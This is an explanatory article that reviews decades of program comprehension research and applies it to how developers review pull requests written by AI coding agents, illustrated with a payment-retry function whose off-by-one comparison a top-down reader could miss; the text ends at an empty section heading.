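# How programmers understand code they did not write, and what this predicts about reviewing code written by AI agents

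## What it means to understand a program someone else wrote

Program comprehension is the work of inferring what source code does and why, well enough for the task at hand. Programmers need it whenever they repair, extend or check a program that someone else wrote, and researchers have run experiments on it since the 1970s. For most of that time "someone else" meant a colleague or a predecessor. Now it is often a coding agent, an AI system that edits files, runs commands and tests, and proposes finished changes. LaToza, in *Theories of Program Comprehension in the Age of LLMs*, a keynote talk of 2025, predicted that programming would become less about coding and more about comprehension. (LLMs are large language models, the systems on which coding agents run.)

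Suppose a developer at an online shop has to approve or reject a pull request, which is a proposed set of code changes that someone reviews before the team merges it into the product. A coding agent wrote all 400 lines, spread across nine files, after another developer asked for failed card payments to be retried automatically. The description is clear, the tests pass and the function names make sense. But one new line calls an older function that sends the charge to the bank. If the first attempt reached the bank and only the reply was lost, a retry might charge the customer twice. The code that determines whether this happens is in a file the agent did not change, so the pull request does not show it.

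Whether the developer opens that file is a matter of review depth, which is how much of a change, and of the code it depends on, a reviewer understands before deciding whether to merge it. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026), a survey on how the same reviewers judge human-written and AI-written pull requests, frames this decision as whether the reviewer has enough evidence to merge with confidence. Part of that evidence is the reviewer's own understanding of the code.

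To understand a program is to have a mental model of it, an internal picture that explains the program and predicts its behaviour. Two people can form very different models of the same code. LaToza's example is a function called getFoldLevel. One less experienced developer read it for ten minutes and reported that it computed a line number and fired an event, but had not seen it change anything. Another went through the loop step by step and, after twelve minutes, found that it did change something. An experienced developer took about a minute to say, "Well, this is just updating a cache" (a cache is a stored copy of results that would otherwise need computing again). The short account is more useful because it gives the function's purpose and lets the developer guess what would break if the function went wrong.

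### Three readers of the same code

The author of code knows what they were trying to do, what they tried first and what they left out. A reviewer who had no part in the work has only the pull request, the surrounding code and whatever answers the author gives. The prompting developer, who instructed a coding agent to do the work, is between these two. In the shop example, they know what they asked for and may have watched some of the work, but they did not choose to call the older payment function and may not know that it exists.

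*The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (2026) describes an experiment with code participants wrote themselves, code they had a language model generate, and code they had never seen. Nine of the participants said generated code usually feels more like unknown code to them. So prompting a model to write code may not make someone its author, even in a weak sense.

Most of the older experiments studied programmers who were unfamiliar with the code. In one survey of 95 comprehension experiments, only one required participants to bring code they had written themselves. When applied to agent-written code, the findings are therefore most directly relevant to a reviewer who neither wrote the change nor prompted for it. Extending them to the developer who prompted for the change is a guess until someone tests it.

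### Understanding for a purpose

For decades researchers measured comprehension without defining it. *Source Code Comprehension* (Wyrich, 2023) proposed defining it as a person's "intentional act and degree of accomplishment in inferring the meaning of source code". This definition implies that comprehension comes in degrees, so it is better to ask how well a reviewer understood the code than whether they did. It also implies that judging the degree means comparing the person's mental model with the actual program, given the person's goal. Someone looking for one bug needs a different model from someone preparing to rewrite the whole module, and a complete model is not always worth having.

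How much a reader needs to understand depends on the task, so a reviewer can't justify a shallow review just by declaring that they understood enough. The shop's reviewer has to predict whether the change will do harm. A mental model that leaves out the lost reply isn't enough for that, even if the reviewer feels finished.

Wyrich also separates three kinds of meaning: what the code does, what it should do, and what its author intended. In the example, the code retries a payment up to three times, and it should do so without charging anyone twice. The author's intention includes the reason for choosing three retries rather than five. A reader can understand exactly what the code does and still know nothing about what it should do or what its author intended.

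Research on how programmers understand code was motivated by software maintenance, in which programmers have to change systems that others built. Shneiderman published memory experiments with programmers in 1976. In 1978 Brooks argued that programmers understand a program by forming hypotheses and refining them, which became the top-down account. A year later Shneiderman and Mayer argued that programmers group statements into larger and larger units, which became the bottom-up account. During the 1980s experimenters compared experts with novices and then studied programmers' mental models, and in 1995 von Mayrhauser and Vans combined five existing models into one. According to Wyrich, theory mostly stalled after that. Researchers refined the old models in the 2000s, watched professionals at work in the 2010s, and have increasingly used eye trackers and brain scanners since. The newest research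 is on AI assistants. Qiao, Shihab and Hundhausen (2025), in *A Systematic Literature Review of the Use of GenAI Assistants*, found 31 studies from 2022 to 2024 on using these tools to help people understand code.

### How researchers measure it

Researchers can't observe a mental model directly, so they give people some code and a task, and infer from their performance what they understood. *40 Years of Designing Code Comprehension Experiments* (Wyrich, Bogner and Wagner, 2022) reviews 95 such experiments published between 1979 and 2019 and records how each one worked. It covers only experiments on bottom-up comprehension, where participants had to work out the meaning of concrete lines of code, but even these all had different designs.

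Recall is the oldest of the tasks. According to the summary in the *Extended Online Appendix* to a later literature review, Shneiderman's participants in 1976 memorised one program in working order and one with its lines shuffled, then tried to write both out word for word. People who understand a program should be able to rebuild its text from the meaning, and Shneiderman concluded that experienced programmers store several statements as one unit. Seven of the 95 experiments used recall. Wyrich and colleagues are wary of it, with good reason. A person can recite lines without knowing what they are for, and a reviewer who has forgotten the exact lines may still know what the payment code does.

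Comprehension questions are more common (33 experiments), but how well they measure understanding depends on the question. In *On the Reliability of Code Comprehension Proxies*, Arvan, De Silva and colleagues (2026) sorted 111 questions from earlier studies. They put 18 in a class typified by "How many loops are there?", which a reader can answer without understanding the program at all.

In 26 experiments, participants had to trace the code by running it in their heads for a given input and stating the output. Some of these experiments also asked comprehension questions. Tracing is hard to fake, but a patient reader can trace a function correctly line by line without knowing its purpose. Working out the correct output also doesn't tell the reader whether the code should produce it.

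Finding a bug that the experimenter planted in the code is the task closest to what a reviewer does. Seven experiments used some kind of bug-finding task. But a reader may find the bug by noticing one suspicious line without reading the rest, or may miss it only because they ran out of time before reaching the right place.

Modifying the code seems to be the most realistic test of comprehension. Participants had to extend a program in three experiments and fix a bug in three others. Wyrich and colleagues object that this measures problem-solving as well as comprehension. AI assistants have made the objection much stronger, because a participant can now produce a working change to code they hardly understand. In *Comprehension-Performance Gap in GenAI-Assisted Brownfield Programming*, Qiao, Hundhausen and colleagues (2025) therefore measured performance and comprehension separately when 18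 graduate students worked on an existing ("brownfield") code base with AI help.

Self-rating is the easiest measure of understanding to collect and probably the worst for judging review. *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (Kaufman and Murali, 2026) had 86 Python programmers judge whether machine-generated assertions were correct and complete. An assertion is a statement in the code about what must be true at a certain point. The programmers judged poorly and were overconfident, and plain-English explanations didn't help overall. An assertion is much smaller than a 400-line change, so the experiment doesn't directly show that reviewers overrate their grasp of whole pull requests, but it is hard to see why they would do better there.

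When participants in *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* rated the code from the experiment, about half reported no difference between what they had written and what they had generated. But when asked about generated code in general, all the participants said they understood it less well than their own. The tasks may have been easy, or people may notice the gap in general but miss it in the specific code they are working on.

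Arvan and colleagues tested 14 of these measures against each other. Five professional engineers first ranked eight pieces of code by difficulty, over three rounds in which they saw anonymous summaries of one another's answers and could revise their own. Then 44 computer science undergraduates worked on the same code. The time students took to answer questions about inputs and outputs matched the experts' ranking best. Ratings and written summaries matched it weakly, and questions about syntax, such as counting loops, barely matched it or correlated negatively with it. Eight pieces of code is a small sample for a correlation, so the order among the better measures could easily change in a repeat, but the poor result for syntax questions is what one would expect.

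However, the ranking is about how difficult the code is. Time is an unreliable measure of how much a particular reviewer understood. Chin and Holmes (2026), in *Put The “Code” Back In “Code Comprehension Study”*, point to experiments in which professionals took longer than students and also did better. A reviewer who approves the shop's 400 lines in four minutes may have found them easy or may have skipped most of them.

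Wyrich notes that the few studies comparing common measures of comprehension overwhelmingly found that they do not correlate. This may explain some of the field's contradictory findings. For example, Chin and Holmes describe one team that found code comments made people think the code was more readable but did not change their comprehension, and a second team that repeated the study and found the reverse.

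The 95 experiments studied what makes code easier to understand, or what goes along with understanding it, but none studied what comprehension leads to. This is a gap for code review, because the experiments didn't test the seemingly obvious assumption that people who understand a change better also make better decisions about it.

### What the classic experiments leave out

The 95 experiments had between 5 and 277 participants, with a median of 34. In 53.7% of the papers all the participants were students, and in 9.5% all were professionals. Some of the famous studies of the 1980s observed professionals, but only a handful each (Letovsky filmed six). The programs were short. One team used pieces of 3 to 24 lines, another aimed for 30 to 70, and a third thought 50 to 100 ideal. Many of the early experiments used Fortran, Cobol, Pascal or other languages that few reviewers see today, while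 almost half of the 95 used Java. Three used code from companies' private projects.

The old languages are probably the least important of these limits, since a reader of Pascal has to work out loops and calls much as a reader of Python does. The use of students matters more, because several studies found that they read code differently from professionals. The small size of the code matters most. In 19 of the experiments, the researchers deliberately chose code that needed no outside context. That made the experiments cleaner but excluded the situation of the shop's reviewer, whose question is answered in another file. When *From Absolute to Relative Code Comprehensibility Prediction* (2025) surveyed 38 people about what makes code hard to understand, 34 named large codebases, more than named any other factor.

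Code length may also distort the older results. Chin and Holmes examined about 604,000 methods (named blocks of code that each do one job) from 49 professionally managed projects in five programming languages. They found that features earlier researchers had used to predict difficulty, such as the amount of branching, increase strongly with the number of lines. Length may therefore be a confounder. Where an experiment seemed to show that branching makes code harder to understand, part of the effect may come from the branching code being longer. Experimenters usually avoid this by using snippets of similar length, but then they learn nothing about the effect of length itself. Even among methods of similar length, the features varied a great deal, so small samples could easily give contradictory results. These problems weaken claims about which features make code hard to understand more than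 they weaken findings about how people read it.

Chin and Holmes assume, without having observed anyone reading code, that code in a well-run project has passed review and that someone has therefore understood it. This is a fairly safe assumption for code that a person wrote, since the author usually understood it even if the reviewer skimmed. When an agent wrote the change, the assumption depends on whether the prompting developer or the reviewer understood it.

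## Reading from the code upwards

A reader who has nothing to go on but the text of the code can still work out what it is for by bottom-up comprehension, grouping statements into larger and larger units. Suppose the agent's pull request for the online shop includes this Python function, whose name gives little away:

```python
1  def pick(payments, now):
2      out = []
3      for p in payments:
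4          if p.status != "failed":
5              continue
6          if p.retries >= 3:
7              continue
8          wait = 60 * 2 ** p.retries
9          if now - p.last_try >= wait:
10             out.append(p)
11     return out
```

On the first pass the reader parses each statement. Line 2 makes an empty list, line 3 starts a loop over the payments, `continue` skips to the next payment, and line 8 multiplies 60 by a power of two. This requires only knowledge of Python. The reader now knows eleven small facts about the code, but not what it does as a whole.

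On the second pass the reader groups lines that work together and gives each group a name that states its purpose:

| Lines | What the group does |
|---|---|
| 4–5 | Ignores payments that did not fail |
| 6–7 | Ignores payments that have already had three retries |
| 8–9 | Checks that enough time has passed, doubling the wait after each retry |
| 2, 10, 11 | Collects the remaining payments and returns them |

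On the third pass, the reader merges the first three groups into one test of whether a payment is due for a retry. The reader then adds the loop and the collecting step to get the whole function, which lists the failed payments due for a retry. The reader can now forget the eleven lines and use that description when reading code that calls `pick`.

But the phrase depends on information that isn't in the function. The reader has guessed that times are in seconds and, more importantly, that "failed" means the bank did not take the money. If older code also sets the status to "failed" when the bank's reply goes missing, `pick` will select payments that customers have already made.

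### Evidence that readers form chunks

Psychologists call these groups chunks, a term from George Miller's work of the 1950s on the limits of short-term memory. Shneiderman and Mayer (1979), in *Syntactic/Semantic Interactions in Programmer Behavior*, applied the idea to programs. In their model, a programmer's long-term memory contains two kinds of knowledge. Syntactic knowledge is the rules of a particular language, which people learn by rote and easily forget. Semantic knowledge is concepts that hold in any language, such as adding up a list. The reader uses both to recognise what a few statements do, then joins these chunks into larger ones to build a layered account of what the program does. The layers are partly independent, so someone may know that a program sorts records without having followed every line.

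Their main evidence was Shneiderman's 1976 experiment, in which 79 people, from non-programmers to experienced professionals, tried to recall a working Fortran program and a shuffled one, each about 20 statements long. The non-programmers recalled both about equally badly. The professionals recalled the working program very well and the shuffled one poorly, so their advantage wasn't simply a better memory for lines of code.

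The mistakes are perhaps better evidence than the scores. Experienced programmers sometimes wrote down a program that worked like the original but had a variable renamed throughout or two statements swapped. Someone rebuilding the program from its meaning would be more likely to make these mistakes than someone reciting its text.

*Knowledge Organization and Skill Differences in Computer Programmers* (McKeithen, Reitman and colleagues, 1981) found much the same pattern with 53 people and a 31-line program. Five times, participants studied the program for two minutes and then wrote down what they remembered. Experts recalled more than beginners when the program was in its normal order, but not significantly more when it was scrambled. There were only six experts, three for each version, so the size of the gap is unreliable. The experts' advantage grew with each trial. In similar experiments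 with chess players, most of the advantage appeared after the first look at the board, which suggests that even expert programmers need several looks to chunk a program.

These experiments are good evidence that experienced readers store code in groups, but they don't settle what the groups are based on. Accounts of Adelson's 1981 recall experiment, for example, disagree. The *Extended Online Appendix* reports that her experts organised lines by what the program did, while Nancy Pennington read the experiment as showing that they grouped routines by similarity of procedure and not by function.

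### Pennington's two models

Pennington (1986), in *Stimulus Structures and Mental Representations In Expert Comprehension of Computer Programs*, investigated whether readers first group code by control flow or by programming plans. Control flow is the order in which statements run, with its sequences, loops and branches. Programming plans are stereotyped pieces of code that achieve common goals. Lines that belong to the same plan can be in different control-flow groups. In `pick`, lines 2 and 10 both belong to the plan for collecting results, but line 2 is outside the loop and line 10 is inside it.

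Pennington had eighty professional programmers, half working in Cobol and half in Fortran, study eight 15-line segments for four and a half minutes each. She then showed them single lines and asked whether each had been in the segment. People recognise an item faster just after seeing one stored near it in memory. The programmers were on average 105 milliseconds faster when the preceding line came from the same control-flow unit than when it came from the same plan. The difference was small, since a correct answer took about 2.7 seconds, but it rose to 237 milliseconds among the quarter who had understood the segments best.

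Their answers to yes-or-no questions fitted this. After several minutes with 15 lines of code, the professionals got 15% wrong on single operations and 21% on control flow, but 28% on data flow (which values affect which others) and 34% on what the program accomplished. Guessing would have got 50% wrong. Pennington had expected programmers to understand function and data flow first, which makes the result somewhat more convincing.

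Pennington then invited 40 of the 80 programmers back, choosing those with the best and worst scores, and gave them a 200-line program that kept track of space for cables in a building design. After 45 minutes of study, they again did better on control flow than on function. In their written summaries, 57% of the statements described procedures and 13% described functions. They then spent up to 30 minutes modifying the program, and when she tested them again, they made fewer errors about data flow and function than about control flow.

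Pennington explained this by proposing that readers build two mental models. The program model, which she called the "textbase", contains the operations and the order in which they run. The situation model describes what the code does in terms of its subject matter, such as cables and the space they take up. Readers build the program model first, and they need time and a reason to build the situation model. Her design can't fully separate the effects of having time and having a reason, because everyone who modified the program had also spent longer with it. But the shift was larger among people she had asked to think aloud, which suggests that time alone doesn't explain it.

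Half of the returning programmers thought aloud. *Expert Programmer Comprehension of Computer Programs* (Pennington, 1986), the project's final report, uses their commentaries to compare good and poor readers. The best readers moved back and forth between the two models. After working out a procedure, they would ask what it meant for the cables, and if the answer made no sense they went back to the code, which gave them a way to discover their own mistakes. Poor readers tended to stay in one model. Some followed the listing in great detail and rarely asked why anything happened. Others jumped from a variable name or a single action to a story about the building, occasionally a fanciful one. The comparison leaves out everyone in the middle, and it doesn't establish that going back and forth caused the better understanding.

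Like Pennington's programmers after the study period, a reviewer has read the code but hasn't changed it, and so probably knows better what runs when than what the code is for. This comparison needs some care because her programs had little documentation, while a pull request usually comes with a description of its purpose. Pennington also suggested that documentation about the real-world domain might help readers build both models together.

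The other reason is the programming languages. In *Direction and Scope of Comprehension-Related Activities by Procedural and Object-Oriented Programmers*, Corritore and Wiedenbeck gave 30 professionals a program of about 800 lines, in C for half of them and in C++ for the rest. C++ lets programmers organise code around the things it deals with, such as passengers and flights. The C++ group opened a smaller share of the files containing the working code (54%, against 70% for the C group) and a larger share of the documentation. The files someone opens are only a rough guide to how they think, but Pennington's programmers may have understood control flow first partly because they worked in Cobol and Fortran.

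### What a reader has to hold in mind

Bottom-up reading is slow partly because the reader must keep track of values that aren't on the screen. Suppose a reader is checking what `pick` does with one payment when the time is 1200. The payment has failed, has had two retries and was last tried at 1000. The wait is 60 × 4 = 240, but only 200 has passed, so the function leaves this payment out. By then the reader has six things to remember: the current time, the status, the number of retries, the time of the last try, the wait and the contents of the list.

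That is close to the limit found in *The Role of Working Memory in Program Tracing* (2021), where participants could hold about seven pairs of variables and values. Simple arithmetic did not reduce that number. But when participants had to recall values to calculate with them, most of their errors could be explained by their using the value of a different variable. A reader of `pick` could easily make this mistake on reaching the second payment, which has its own status, retry count and time.

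The order of reading also matters. Participants who looked values up only when they needed them made more memory errors than those who traced the program from top to bottom. The programs were short and had no branches, and a programmer at work can take notes or run the code, so the result may not carry over to large systems. But a reviewer who follows a call into another file is also looking something up on demand, and has to remember the unfinished function while reading the new one.

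Chunking relieves this load. Once the reader has named lines 8 and 9 "enough time has passed", they can forget the numbers. But they can't safely name a chunk that contains a call until they know what the called function does. If that function calls another, the reader must remember two unfinished chunks and their values.

### What a diff leaves out

Reviewers usually read a diff, which shows the lines that a change adds and removes. Git, the most common tool for tracking changes, also shows three unchanged lines on each side by default. Suppose `pick` is already in the shop's code and the agent only raises the retry limit on line 6 from three to five. The diff then shows lines 3 to 9 and probably the function's first line as a label. The reader can form the chunks for the status and the retry limit and can see that something depends on the wait. But line 10 is missing, so the diff doesn't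 show what happens to a payment that passes all the tests. The function might retry the payment or cancel the order.

Shneiderman and Mayer argued that chunking works best when the reader can determine what a group of statements does from local information alone. A new function meets this condition fairly well because the diff contains all of it, but a small edit to an old function often doesn't. Pennington took her 15-line segments from larger programs but chose ones that did something sensible in isolation, which the code in a diff may not. Her error rates are therefore more likely to be too low than too high for someone reading fragments, unless the description of the change supplies the missing context.

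In terms of her two models, a diff lets the reader build much of the program model for the changed lines, because it shows their operations and branches. Data flow is harder to follow, because a value may come from one file and take effect in another. The situation model is the hardest to build from a diff, since what a change means for customers usually depends on code that the change didn't touch. The shop's reviewer can open the file that determines whether a customer pays twice, but first has to realise that there is something to look for.

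### Whether it matters that an agent wrote the code

In the bottom-up account, it does not matter who wrote the code. If an agent and a colleague write the same code, a reader who knows neither of them must parse the same statements and hold the same values in mind. An agent changes the reader's task at this level only if it writes different code, such as longer functions, deeper nesting or worse names.

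Nesting adds to the memory load. `pick` deals with one condition at a time, but if an equivalent version put line 10 inside three nested `if` statements, the reader would have to remember all three conditions to know when it runs. Splitting code into smaller functions can help if it is split well. Shneiderman and Mayer had 30 students read the same program in one of three forms. The students scored 89.5 out of 100 when each part had a clear purpose, 77.3 when the program was in one piece and 67.9 when the division was arbitrary. The differences fell short of the usual standard of statistical significance, and in a second experiment, with 39 students of another machine's language, the undivided program did best. So code that an agent has split into many small functions isn't necessarily easier to read.

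Comments can also help or hinder. In another of Shneiderman and Mayer's experiments, 60 beginners modified a 26-line program. Those given one five-line comment describing the program's overall purpose did better than those given many comments explaining every line or two. This result suggests that if an agent comments every statement by repeating what it does, the comments will hinder readers, or at least beginners.

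The evidence on names is a little mixed. Shneiderman and Mayer found that meaningful variable names helped first- and second-year students understand short programs. According to the *Extended Online Appendix*, Teasley found in 1994 that poor names made it harder for novices to grasp what a program was for but had no effect on experienced programmers. But Qiao and colleagues cite an experiment by Cates and colleagues in which names became the most important factor as the code grew more complex. A reviewer with 400 lines across nine files is probably closer to the complex case. If the agent had named the function `payments_due_for_retry`, the reviewer could make a good guess at its purpose before reading it, then check the guess against the eleven lines.

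## Reading from expectations downwards

A reader who starts from the name `payments_due_for_retry` expects a check for failure, a limit on retries and a waiting period, and looks for each one. This is top-down comprehension, in which the reader guesses what the program does and then looks for evidence in the code. Readers need some shortcut, because a single programmer can't understand most modern programs in full, as Siegmund, Peitek and colleagues (2017) point out in *Measuring Neural Efficiency of Program Comprehension*. But the guess also determines which lines the reader looks at closely.

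### Brooks's theory as a procedure

Ruven Brooks published a fuller version of his 1978 theory in 1983. He started from how programs come about. A programmer turns a real-world problem into code by working through several areas of knowledge. In an example from von Mayrhauser and Vans (1995), in *Program Comprehension During Software Maintenance and Evolution*, a program that maintains stock levels draws on knowledge of inventories, accounting, mathematics and a programming language. Someone who has only the finished code must reconstruct the links between these areas, and Brooks argued that they do it by guessing and checking. Tiemens (1989), in *Cognitive Models of Program Comprehension*, describes the process in roughly these steps:

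1. The reader forms a primary hypothesis about what the whole program does. They do this as soon as they know anything about its purpose, and the program's name is usually enough.
2. From this they derive subsidiary hypotheses, using what they know about the subject and about programming. If a program retries payments, some part of it must choose which ones.
3. They break one of these down further until it is specific enough to check against something visible in the code or the documentation.
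4. They scan the code for beacons, which are features that signal a familiar operation. A pair of loops in which the code compares two values and swaps them is a beacon for a sort.
5. If the evidence satisfies them, they bind the hypothesis to the lines it explains and treat those lines as understood. If not, they change the hypothesis or reinterpret the lines.
6. They return to an earlier hypothesis that they have not yet checked.

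Names in the code can also suggest a hypothesis. *Reading Computer Programs* (Deimel and Naveda, 1990) gives the example of a reader who sees a variable called DISTTBL, guesses that it stores a table of distances, and reads on to check.

While scanning, the reader also notices strong beacons unrelated to the current hypothesis. Someone who comes across a sort while looking for the retry limit will tend to assume later that the program sorts something. But beacons are only probable evidence. Code that swaps two values, for example, might belong to a sort or to an undo command.

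Von Mayrhauser and Vans list three ways a hypothesis can fail. The reader can't find any code that would confirm it, the same code fits several hypotheses, or some code remains unexplained. Any of these gives the reader a reason to keep looking.

But readers don't always give up the hypothesis. According to Tiemens, people can rarely think of many alternatives that would produce the same behaviour, so they usually keep trying to fit the code to the hypothesis they have. If a program prints numbers in ascending order, a reader will probably keep believing that it sorts them even after failing to find a sort, although the numbers might have arrived in order. Von Mayrhauser and Vans report that experts discard questionable hypotheses much more quickly than novices do, so experience seems to weaken this habit, though it may not remove it.

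### What ends the search

In Brooks's theory, a reader has understood a program completely when every hypothesis has code to support it and every piece of code belongs to a hypothesis. Someone who held to that standard would have to look at all the code. But the reader also decides whether a hypothesis has enough support, and the reader's purpose determines which hypotheses they pursue at all. In Tiemens's example, someone fixing the format of a program's output may never form a hypothesis about its input or calculations.

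How much someone reads depends largely on how much evidence it takes to satisfy them. One reviewer may accept that a function limits retries because they saw the word `MAX_RETRIES`. Another may want to work out what happens to a payment that has reached the limit. Both are following Brooks's procedure. Von Mayrhauser and Vans describe a similar difference between shallow reasoning, which matches code to a familiar pattern without analysing it in depth, and deep reasoning, which looks for causal relationships between the parts. Many experts use shallow reasoning when they recognise a pattern.

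This makes the theory better at explaining where readers look than at predicting when they will stop. It also had little direct evidence at first. Deimel and Naveda call it "sensible and serviceable" but somewhat dogmatic in treating top-down reading as the main process, since programmers filmed at work switched freely between directions. The more specific claims, that experienced readers have expectations about code and use beacons to check them, have much better support.

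### Programming plans and rules of discourse

A reader can only guess what a program will contain if they know what such programs usually contain. Soloway and Ehrlich (1984), in *Empirical Studies of Programming Knowledge*, proposed that experts can do this because they have two kinds of knowledge. The first is programming plans, like the one for collecting results in `pick`. A counter goes up by one each time round a loop, while a running total goes up by the latest value. In the programming language, both are assignments to a variable, but a programmer recognizes them as different plans.

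The model that Soloway developed with Adelson and Ehrlich divides plans into three levels, from general to specific. A strategic plan for the shop's payments might be to retry the charge until it succeeds or the program reaches a limit. A tactical plan is a local method that doesn't depend on the language, such as doubling the wait after each attempt. An implementation plan is the code that carries out that method, such as `60 * 2 ** p.retries`. A reader who knows all three can start from the strategic plan and predict something like the code.

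Soloway and Ehrlich called the second kind of knowledge rules of discourse. These are the conventions by which programmers combine plans into programs. Von Mayrhauser and Vans list several:

- A program updates a variable in the same way as it set the variable up.
- It contains no dead code, meaning code that serves no purpose.
- If it tests a condition, the condition can be true.
- No piece of code does two jobs in a way that isn't obvious.
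- An `if` introduces something that happens once, and a `while` something that may have to happen repeatedly.

Tiemens adds the rule that if a variable's name is a word, the word relates to the variable's purpose. Programming languages don't enforce these rules, but readers draw conclusions from them all the time.

To test whether experts rely on this knowledge, Soloway and Ehrlich wrote plan-like programs, which followed the rules, and unplan-like ones, which did not. A small Python example shows the difference. Suppose that all the numbers are between 1 and 1,000, and that the reader has to fill in the missing symbol:

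```python
largest = 0
for n in numbers:
    if n ___ largest:
        largest = n
```

The answer is `>`, and the code finds the largest number. If the first line were `largest = 999999` and the rest stayed the same, the answer would have to be `<`, because with `>` the variable would never change. The code would then find the smallest number and store it under the name `largest`. This version works, but it breaks the rule about names, and a reader who relies on that rule will fill in `>` again.

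Soloway and Ehrlich asked programmers at several levels of experience to fill in a missing line in unfamiliar programs, some plan-like and some unplan-like. They also asked participants to study a program and then recall it word for word. Experts did significantly better on the plan-like code than on the unplan-like code, and lost much of their advantage over novices when the code broke the conventions.

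The first line of the example determines the answer, so an expert who fills in the conventional `>` has relied on the name and ignored evidence on the screen. The error is more than a failure to guess what an unconventional author would do.

Experts lost their advantage in the recall experiments with shuffled programs, but those programs make no sense, so the experts might simply have been good at reading code that works. Unplan-like programs do work, and experts lost their advantage on them too. Their advantage therefore seems to depend partly on other programmers writing code in the usual way.

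Experience may even strengthen this dependence. The *Extended Online Appendix* describes a 1990 experiment by Davies in which programmers had to choose, as quickly as possible, the fragment that completed a program. Experts and intermediates both used plans, though intermediates found them harder to access, and only experts used the rules of discourse. In another experiment, programmers had to predict the exact output of ten small Python programs. Experience helped in most cases but could hurt significantly when related statements broke the reader's assumptions.

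However, programmers don't all have the same conventions in memory. The *Extended Online Appendix* reports that in 1987 Vessey found great variation between programmers and no sign of standardised scripts. A year later, Gilmore and Green concluded that plans are specific to a programming language. In another experiment from 1990, Davies found that people with experience in program design used plans more than people with similar programming experience but no design experience. So a function that looks standard to one reviewer may look odd to another, and it is hard to predict which of them will slow down.

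### Beacons that help and beacons that mislead

Susan Wiedenbeck tested whether beacons exist by having experts and novices study a program briefly and write down what they remembered. She assumed that if people recall a line well after a short look, it was important to their understanding. Tiemens gives the results of this 1986 experiment:

| | Beacon lines recalled | Other lines recalled |
|---|---|---|
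| Experts | 77% | 47% |
| Novices | 13% | 30% |

The experts' figures are good evidence that they paid particular attention to the beacons. The novices' reversal probably means little. Lines containing only a word such as "begin" or "end" counted as other lines, and these were easy to recall. Novices also tended to remember the program from the top, while many of the beacons were deep inside it. Only two comparisons were statistically significant: experts recalled more beacon lines than novices did, and more beacon lines than other lines.

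Experts sometimes remembered only the general type of operation they had seen, for example that there was a sort but not which kind. That is enough for many purposes, but it shows that a programmer can recognise an operation and still know very little about how the particular program carries it out.

Wiedenbeck followed this up in 1991 with four studies of novices and advanced programmers, which the *Extended Online Appendix* summarises. The first used programs with ordinary or disguised beacons, and the second used typical or untypical examples of a kind of program. In the third, some of the code contained a false beacon, which signalled an operation the program did not perform. In all three, participants described what the program did, rated their confidence in their understanding and tried to recall the code. The fourth used one correct program and three versions with lines missing. Wiedenbeck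 asked participants to say what the program did and explain anything that seemed wrong with it.

She concluded that beacons reduce how deeply people study a program and how much of it they simulate, which means running it in their heads. Advanced programmers made better use of beacons than novices and relied on them more. But false beacons tended to mislead people about what a program was for. It is easy to see how this could happen with code like the following:

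```python
for i in range(len(items) // 2):
    items[i], items[-1 - i] = items[-1 - i], items[i]
```

The code swaps values inside a loop, which von Mayrhauser and Vans give as a beacon for sorting, but it reverses the list. A sort of this kind would also need to compare values, and this code doesn't. A reader who was satisfied with the swap would not notice that the comparison is missing, because they wouldn't look for a second beacon.

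Later work suggests that names are among the strongest beacons. *The Roles Beacons Play in Comprehension for Novice and Expert Programmers* (Crosby, Scholtz and Wiedenbeck, 2002) reports three experiments, with 45, 30 and 19 people. The strongest cue was the function's header, the line that gives its name and inputs. Participants also gave higher ratings when names were meaningful. *Code Beacons and the Cognitive Anchors of Code Comprehension*, a textbook page, cites 2006 work by Lawrie and colleagues in which full English words were the best identifiers for confirming a hypothesis. It adds that when a function has no comments, readers depend almost entirely on names to learn how the code relates to the real world.

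A function's name is the strongest cue to its purpose, but the function's behaviour doesn't guarantee that the name is accurate, because a programmer can rename a function without changing what it does. Names are usually accurate, since programmers have good reason to make them so. But even an accurate name only describes what the function is meant to do, and the body may do it incorrectly.

### A wrong boundary that survives

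Suppose the shop allows three retries for each payment. The agent has written this function, in which `p.retries` is the number of retries already made:

```python
1  MAX_RETRIES = 3
2
3  def payments_due_for_retry(payments, now):
4      due = []
5      for p in payments:
6          if p.status != "failed":
7              continue
8          if p.retries > MAX_RETRIES:
9              continue
10         wait = 60 * 2 ** p.retries
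11         if now - p.last_try >= wait:
12             due.append(p)
13     return due
```

Line 8 should use `>=`, as the earlier version did. When a payment has had three retries, the function checks whether 3 is greater than 3. It isn't, so the function doesn't skip the payment. The wait is 60 × 8 = 480 seconds, so the function returns the payment for a fourth retry eight minutes after the last attempt.

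A top-down reader takes the primary hypothesis from the name: the function lists payments that are due for a retry. Anyone who has seen code like this will expect four things, and all four are easy to find:

| What the reader expects | The beacon they find | Lines they treat as understood |
|---|---|---|
| The function ignores payments that did not fail | `p.status != "failed"` | 6–7 |
| It stops after three retries | `MAX_RETRIES = 3` and a comparison with it | 1, 8–9 |
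| It waits longer after each retry | `2 ** p.retries` | 10–11 |
| It collects the payments and returns them | `due.append(p)` and `return due` | 4–5, 12–13 |

The reader stops at this point because none of the three warning signs has appeared. The reader has found code for every hypothesis, no line fits two hypotheses, and no line remains unexplained, which meets Brooks's standard for complete understanding.

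The reader misses the fault because the hypothesis "it stops after three retries" is too general to distinguish `>` from `>=`, since either symbol looks like a limit. If the reader broke it down once more, into "it skips a payment that has had exactly three retries", they could check it in a few seconds. But readers break a hypothesis down only until they can match it to something visible in the code, and they had already matched this one to `MAX_RETRIES`.

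Crosby and colleagues found that people have trouble recalling the direction of a comparison operator. This suggests that people can remember that the code compared two values but not how, although mixing up "less than" and "greater than" is not quite the same as overlooking an equals sign.

The theory also predicts that a top-down reader should notice missing or strange parts more easily than a wrong detail in a part they expected. If the agent had left out the limit, the reader would have looked for it and found nothing. If it had added a line that cancelled the customer's order, none of the reader's hypotheses would have explained the line. Wiedenbeck's studies support this only indirectly, because her false beacons misled people about the purpose of a program, whereas the shop's reader has understood the purpose correctly. The more relevant result is that beacons reduce simulation, since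 simulating the function with the right value would expose the fault.

Reading bottom-up can also miss the difference. A reader who traces a payment with two retries gets the same result from both versions of the function. So does a test that uses one payment with no retries and another with ten. Only a payment with exactly three retries gives different results, and the reader or tester has to think of trying it.

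### Plausible faults in agent-written code

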